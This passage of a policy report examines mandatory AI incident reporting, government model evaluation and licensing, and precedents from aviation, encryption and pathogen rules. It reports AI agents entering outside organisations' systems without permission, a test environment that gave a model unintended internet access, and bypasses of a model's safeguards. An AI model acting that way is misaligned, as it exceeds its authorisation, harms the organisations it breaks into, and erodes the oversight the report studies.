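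The companies' handling of a discovery in cryptography was more impressive. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

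In response to the warning, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to switch to the newer standards faster. The Record reported that the US government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

A legal duty probably would not have improved much on this. Forcing the companies to publish quickly could have helped attackers. A rule requiring a confidential report to the government would mostly have matched what the companies did anyway, though it would also have bound a less careful developer that wanted to publish first.

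The case is weaker evidence of whether companies will report their own failures. A company gains prestige by finding a weakness in widely used cryptography, but if its agent breaks into a government website, the company may face a criminal investigation and has much more reason to delay reporting the break-in.

### Whether a legal duty would discourage disclosure

Companies worried about bad publicity even without a law that could fine them over a report. Reuters reported that OpenAI kept quiet about the German forum while it was facing criticism over Hugging Face. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect companies to say less if a report can lead to a fine, but a confidential report to a regulator might have been easier to make than a public announcement.

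The threat of legal trouble did not stop OpenAI from disclosing more cases either. In September, Australian ministers said a task force would consider whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and in October OpenAI disclosed its four additional incidents. This is weak evidence that legal risk does not deter disclosure, because the company had already promised to publish more and may have left out its most awkward cases.

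A greater danger is that companies would stop looking for break-ins. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of theirs by voluntarily searching old records, and most of the victims had noticed nothing. If every discovery led to a fine, a company could save money by searching less. A good law would therefore punish concealment and failure to monitor more severely than an incident the company found and promptly reported.

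Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against hacking. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, while a duty to report would not.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations, with access to training data and permission to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some critics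 of OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood want Congress to require companies to accept such investigations after serious incidents.

Proposals for reporting AI incidents usually take aviation as their model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. It can recommend changes but cannot fine an airline. Lawyers may not use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages, though they can use facts its investigators gathered. NASA runs a separate confidential system for near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

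Nuclear power has stricter rules. A plant operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about an emergency within an hour and about many less serious events within four or eight. A detailed written report usually follows within 60 days. The commission also keeps its own inspectors at the plants.

An AI version could combine these methods. If a developer's model entered another organisation's systems, the developer would quickly tell the government and the victim, preserve the records, and send a fuller account later. A later deadline for the full account would suit AI, since Anthropic needed more than a month to correct its first explanation. Independent investigators would take over the worst cases. The developer would also report near misses confidentially, including harmless escapes from a test environment, such as the internet access at OpenAI in May.

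One objection to mandatory reporting is that AI incidents are much harder to define than plane crashes. When Anthropic searched 481 million records, its first filter flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found only the four break-ins it already knew about. If a law covered every suspicious action, regulators could receive more reports than they could read. A narrower law could require immediate reports only when a model had entered an outside system without permission or its developer had lost control of the model.

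Investigators may also learn less from an AI incident than from an aircraft accident. They can often find the part that failed in an aircraft, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's poor reasoning. Yet several of the failures in 2026 were ordinary, such as an open internet connection and a risky test run without monitoring. Other developers could check for those immediately.

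A third objection is that a detailed report could help a competitor copy a model or a criminal repeat an attack, and a government store of such reports would attract spies. Investigators could publish the general lesson and keep the technical details confidential, but the public would then have to trust the investigators, as it has to trust METR now.

Reporting is also only part of how these industries stay safe. A new airliner needs government approval before it carries passengers, and a nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. AI companies would accept incident reporting much more easily without advance approval, but reporting alone would suit frequent computer break-ins much better than engineered pathogens, where even one incident could be a disaster.

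## Whether the government could run such rules well

Aviation and nuclear regulators have large staffs and decades of experience with published rules. The agencies that would review AI models are new to this work, and the most important of them conducts its reviews in secret. A review that missed a model's dangers would delay its release without making anyone safer, so the case for binding rules depends partly on how good the reviewers are.

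### Staff, money and clearances

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that this is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's total for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimated that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

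The administration has requested $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for fiscal 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 and leave nothing for computing.

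The centre has also lacked steady leadership. One director lost his job within days of starting in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as well. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more attention and money. A June bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre by statute, making it harder for a president to close.

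CAISI has done useful work despite these problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The NSA is far larger, but its budget, staff numbers and tests of AI models are classified. It hacks foreign networks and opened an AI Security Center in 2023, so it should be able to judge a model's hacking ability well. It has much less reason to employ virologists, yet the American AI Security Act would require it to judge biological and chemical dangers too. A taskforce that CAISI leads could help, because it includes experts from the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes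 New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Access to classified knowledge of foreign hackers' methods is one of the main reasons for having the government do the testing, but a tester without a security clearance cannot use that knowledge.

Outside companies can supply some of the missing expertise. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Scale is partly owned by Meta, which bought a 49% stake in 2025 and may have to submit its own models for review.

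### Whether 30 days is enough

Thirty days is long enough to test a model for some dangers if the tests exist before it arrives. Britain's AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it took 15.4 hours. Testers can also find weak safeguards quickly. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards within two days of its release, so a competent government team could probably have found the same bypass in a month.

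A model's performance on a test depends heavily on the software around it, so reviewers have to experiment with that software to find the model's best performance. IFP adds that they must read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world.

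In biology, a paper exercise like Anthropic's takes days. The large laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so nobody could repeat it for each new model within 30 or even 60 days.

Rare behaviour is harder still to find. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment once in every 10,000 runs. Reviewers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, they would spend about $5 million, half of CAISI's annual budget. If customers then ran the agent a million times a day, it would break out about 100 times a day. No affordable review before release can rule this out, so a law would also need to require monitoring after release.

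The workload would also depend on the number of models. If six developers each released a new model every three months, the NSA would have about two reviews under way at any time with a 30-day limit, and about four with a 60-day limit. The American AI Security Act would add reviews of substantially modified versions.

### The classified threshold

Executive Order 14409 keeps secret both the NSA's hacking benchmark and the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes this secrecy but explains that it exists because adversaries could use a published benchmark to work out which exploits the government can detect. A secret test is also harder to cheat on, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and release it with its other hacking abilities intact.

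Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that outsiders cannot see how the NSA set the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Without security clearance, even a developer's engineers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

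The public has also learned less from CAISI. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for publication to continue, partly because CAISI's reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses about security flaws (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). CAISI still published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer, but by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

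Publication helps people find mistakes. In its public account of Zero Energy, AISI disclosed that an error in a router's settings had made part of the attack easier. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar error, nobody outside can point it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so the agency has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

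The NSA could keep the questions secret and still describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to take over a well-defended company network without help, much as AISI describes its ranges without giving away the solutions. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they may be short of staff. Katie Moussouris considered the vulnerability team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the proposed centres, too small for its work on Gold Eagle.

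The European Union's approach is more open. Its AI Act states when officials may demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out. The Act also sets a public threshold, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can tell whether they have crossed it, although training compute is a much cruder measure of danger than the NSA's test of ability.

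### The claim that the government already licenses models

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now licenses frontier models without a law allowing it to. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* observes that the executive order invokes no statute. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news".

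In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner says OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. A White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission. Both can be right, because a government request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of rules. He says officials could secretly name one political party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other. He has no evidence that they have done this, but the order sets no criteria that would prevent it.

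Some supporters of licensing dislike this version of it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but calls the June order arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after the model's release. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the approvals were "almost vibes-based" and that officials had hired too few experts.

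### Export controls on a model

Commerce did not publish the legal basis for its June order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought it had most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Under that law's regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never controlled access to an AI model this way. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework for the order at least plausible, even though he had filed a brief for Anthropic in a separate case against the Pentagon.

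To use export law, the government has to identify what is being exported. Model weights are the clearest candidate, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. A control on weights alone would have applied only to foreign employees, including researchers who might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers were controlled technology because they contained information needed to develop hacking tools, but that argument would not cover ordinary answers, such as holiday plans.

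A ban on all foreign use therefore needed a further argument. Commerce could have argued that Fable's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a claim Anthropic disputed. Or it could have treated any remote use of the model as an export. But export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Courts could take the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover such access.

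Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger. They restrict foreigners' access, so a company that could check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, including American criminals. The controls generally do not apply to published information, and when the Biden administration briefly restricted exports of model weights, it exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

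Anthropic would have found the order hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the export-control act from the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies. The company could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond the act. The government soon withdrew the order, so no court has decided these questions.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

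Suspicion about the government's motives began with a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He signed the formal determination four days later.

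The administration also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these measures and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

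| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in November | Permanent injunction against the government | Exclusion stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

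The California judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court did not reject the judge's reading of the first statute, but held that the second is broader and requires no hostile intent (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but treated this as a harmless error.

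The Pentagon cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during combat, and they resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because the case involved national security. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

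Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials told the court that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before finding its reasons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

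The case matters for regulation because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would decide what Anthropic had to change before releasing a model, even while the Defense Department was fighting the company in court. Developers could also face conflicting demands if a safety law required them to prevent certain uses and the Pentagon treated such restrictions as a supply-chain risk. The former officials warned that this would discourage safeguards. However, filters against criminal hackers are much less likely to cause such a conflict than limits on military use.

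### Published standards, courts and Congress

Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace improvised orders with a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Conner accepts that the president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but he would require the government to disclose its use of that power, let companies challenge it in court and possibly let Congress override it. These protections would apply whichever law the government relied on, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

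A published standard would probably have helped most in June, when no rule set out how serious a bypass had to be. Officials would also have had to explain why the same abilities were acceptable in GPT-5.5.

Court review is useful only if it comes quickly. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional claims. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it. Congress could allow a quick hearing in which a judge examines classified evidence in private. Even then, the D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that judges may defer heavily to the government once it cites national security.

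A congressional override is harder to design. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. Congress has to pass a law, and a president who supported the order would have good reason to veto it. Congress could instead make orders expire unless it voted to extend them. The FRONTIER Act's final orders also expire, but the Secretary of Commerce could renew them without asking Congress.

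### Encryption and intrusion software

The United States has used export controls on security technology before, with poor results. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could easily export web browsers only if the browsers used short keys, typically 40 bits for encrypting traffic and 512 bits for exchanging keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, cracked one in eight days with about 120 computers. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and a 1999 study led by George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

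The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many servers kept accepting the weak keys. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick a browser and a server into using them, in an attack called FREAK. Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first, as was the NSA's public website. A second attack that year, Logjam, exploited another weakness left over from the same policy.

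A rule that makes a product less secure for foreigners can therefore endanger Americans years later. This applies only partly to AI models. Encryption mostly protects people, while a frontier model can also be used to attack them, so there is a better reason to restrict frontier models. Anthropic can also replace Fable's safeguards in a day because it runs the model on its own servers, whereas thousands of organisations each had to change their settings to remove the weak keys.

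The encryption controls also faced a constitutional challenge from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on speech because it gave officials too much discretion and offered no adequate review. The ruling is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. But it suggests that an AI licensing law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had clear standards and a quick appeal process.

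Export controls caused trouble for defenders again in 2013. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on tools for creating and operating "intrusion software". They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the controls also covered technology for developing such software. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign software maker often has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could include information covered by the controls.

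The Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 without an adequate exception for this work. It received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and Google said it might need thousands of export licences. Commerce dropped the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the controls with Moussouris among its technical experts. In December 2017 the members exempted information that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

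This is the closest of the four precedents to the June order, because the same bureau handles these controls and both cases involve information that attackers and defenders use. The June order repeated part of the mistake by cutting off foreign security staff and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. The controls also did little to stop some of the companies they were meant to restrict. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016.

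### Dangerous pathogens

Rules on pathogens restrict who may possess them, which makes them a better example for guarding AI model weights. The United States began regulating transfers of "select agents", such as anthrax and Ebola, in the 1990s. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required laboratories that possess these agents to register with the government and keep the agents secure. Anyone with access must pass an FBI background check.

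Many scientists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) tested this by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. The number of papers and researchers grew, and laboratories collaborated more. But researchers left the field faster than those studying an unregulated bacterium, and the cost of producing a paper rose roughly twofold to fivefold. Some of that increase may have come from the large amount of new biodefence funding, which paid for buildings and equipment as well as experiments. The funding probably also explains why research grew despite the rules.

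No one knows whether the rules prevented an attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher with authorised access, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before a trial. In 2015 the Defense Department found that one of its laboratories had for years shipped live anthrax that staff believed they had killed. Vetting reduces the risk from outsiders more than the risk from trusted staff or careless procedures.

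The same limits would apply to background checks for people who can reach model weights or use an unrestricted model. A leak would be worse in one respect, because a thief can copy weights without anything going missing. But research on dangerous pathogens survived strict checks when the government funded it generously, which offers some reassurance to defenders who worry about vetting.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

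In May 2021, criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The account they used did not require a second proof of identity. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Until then, federal cybersecurity guidance for pipelines had been voluntary.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding directive within three weeks. It required the most important operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. A second directive in July required detailed technical measures by set deadlines. Operators complained that some of these measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls pumps and valves, where a hasty update can stop the flow.

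The TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours, then rewrote the directive in July 2022. Operators had to achieve certain results, such as separating office networks from control systems and detecting intruders, but could propose their own methods for TSA approval. They also had to test whether the measures worked. It is hard to say how many attacks the directives prevented, because nobody knows which operators would have made the same changes anyway.

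The agency began with little expertise. Its pipeline security branch had one employee in 2014, according to the Government Accountability Office, and had to hire while issuing orders. This is an encouraging precedent for CAISI, but pipelines change far more slowly than AI models. If a bad AI rule took a year to correct, several new models could appear in that time.

The TSA also had explicit legal power to issue emergency security directives. The Environmental Protection Agency had no such clear power in 2023, when it reinterpreted an older law to try to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems. Three states and two industry groups challenged the policy, an appeals court suspended it, and the agency withdrew it that October. The policy failed because its legal basis was weak, and an AI rule built on export controls could fail for the same reason.

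### Features that helped or hurt defenders

The pipeline directives required defenders to improve their own systems, while the encryption controls limited the tools they could buy. The Wassenaar text did harm because it described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. It became workable once the members named the defensive uses they wanted to protect. An AI law could also protect defensive uses by guaranteeing vetted security teams access to a model during a review or an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce limit a model's restrictions to certain users or purposes, but it doesn't require the Secretary to exempt defenders.

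How quickly officials could correct a mistake also mattered. The TSA could rewrite its directive in a year because it alone controlled it, while changes to the intrusion-software controls needed the agreement of some 40 governments. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce quickly raise the act's thresholds, but not lower them.

Rules that required a result suited defenders better than rules that prescribed a method. A law could require developers to keep a capable thief from copying their model weights and to hire outsiders to check, without specifying the equipment. Such a rule would hardly affect a hospital's access to a model. Screening users is more likely to hinder defenders. Judging by the pathogen rules, the government should expect to pay for some of the extra work if it wants defensive research to continue at the same pace.
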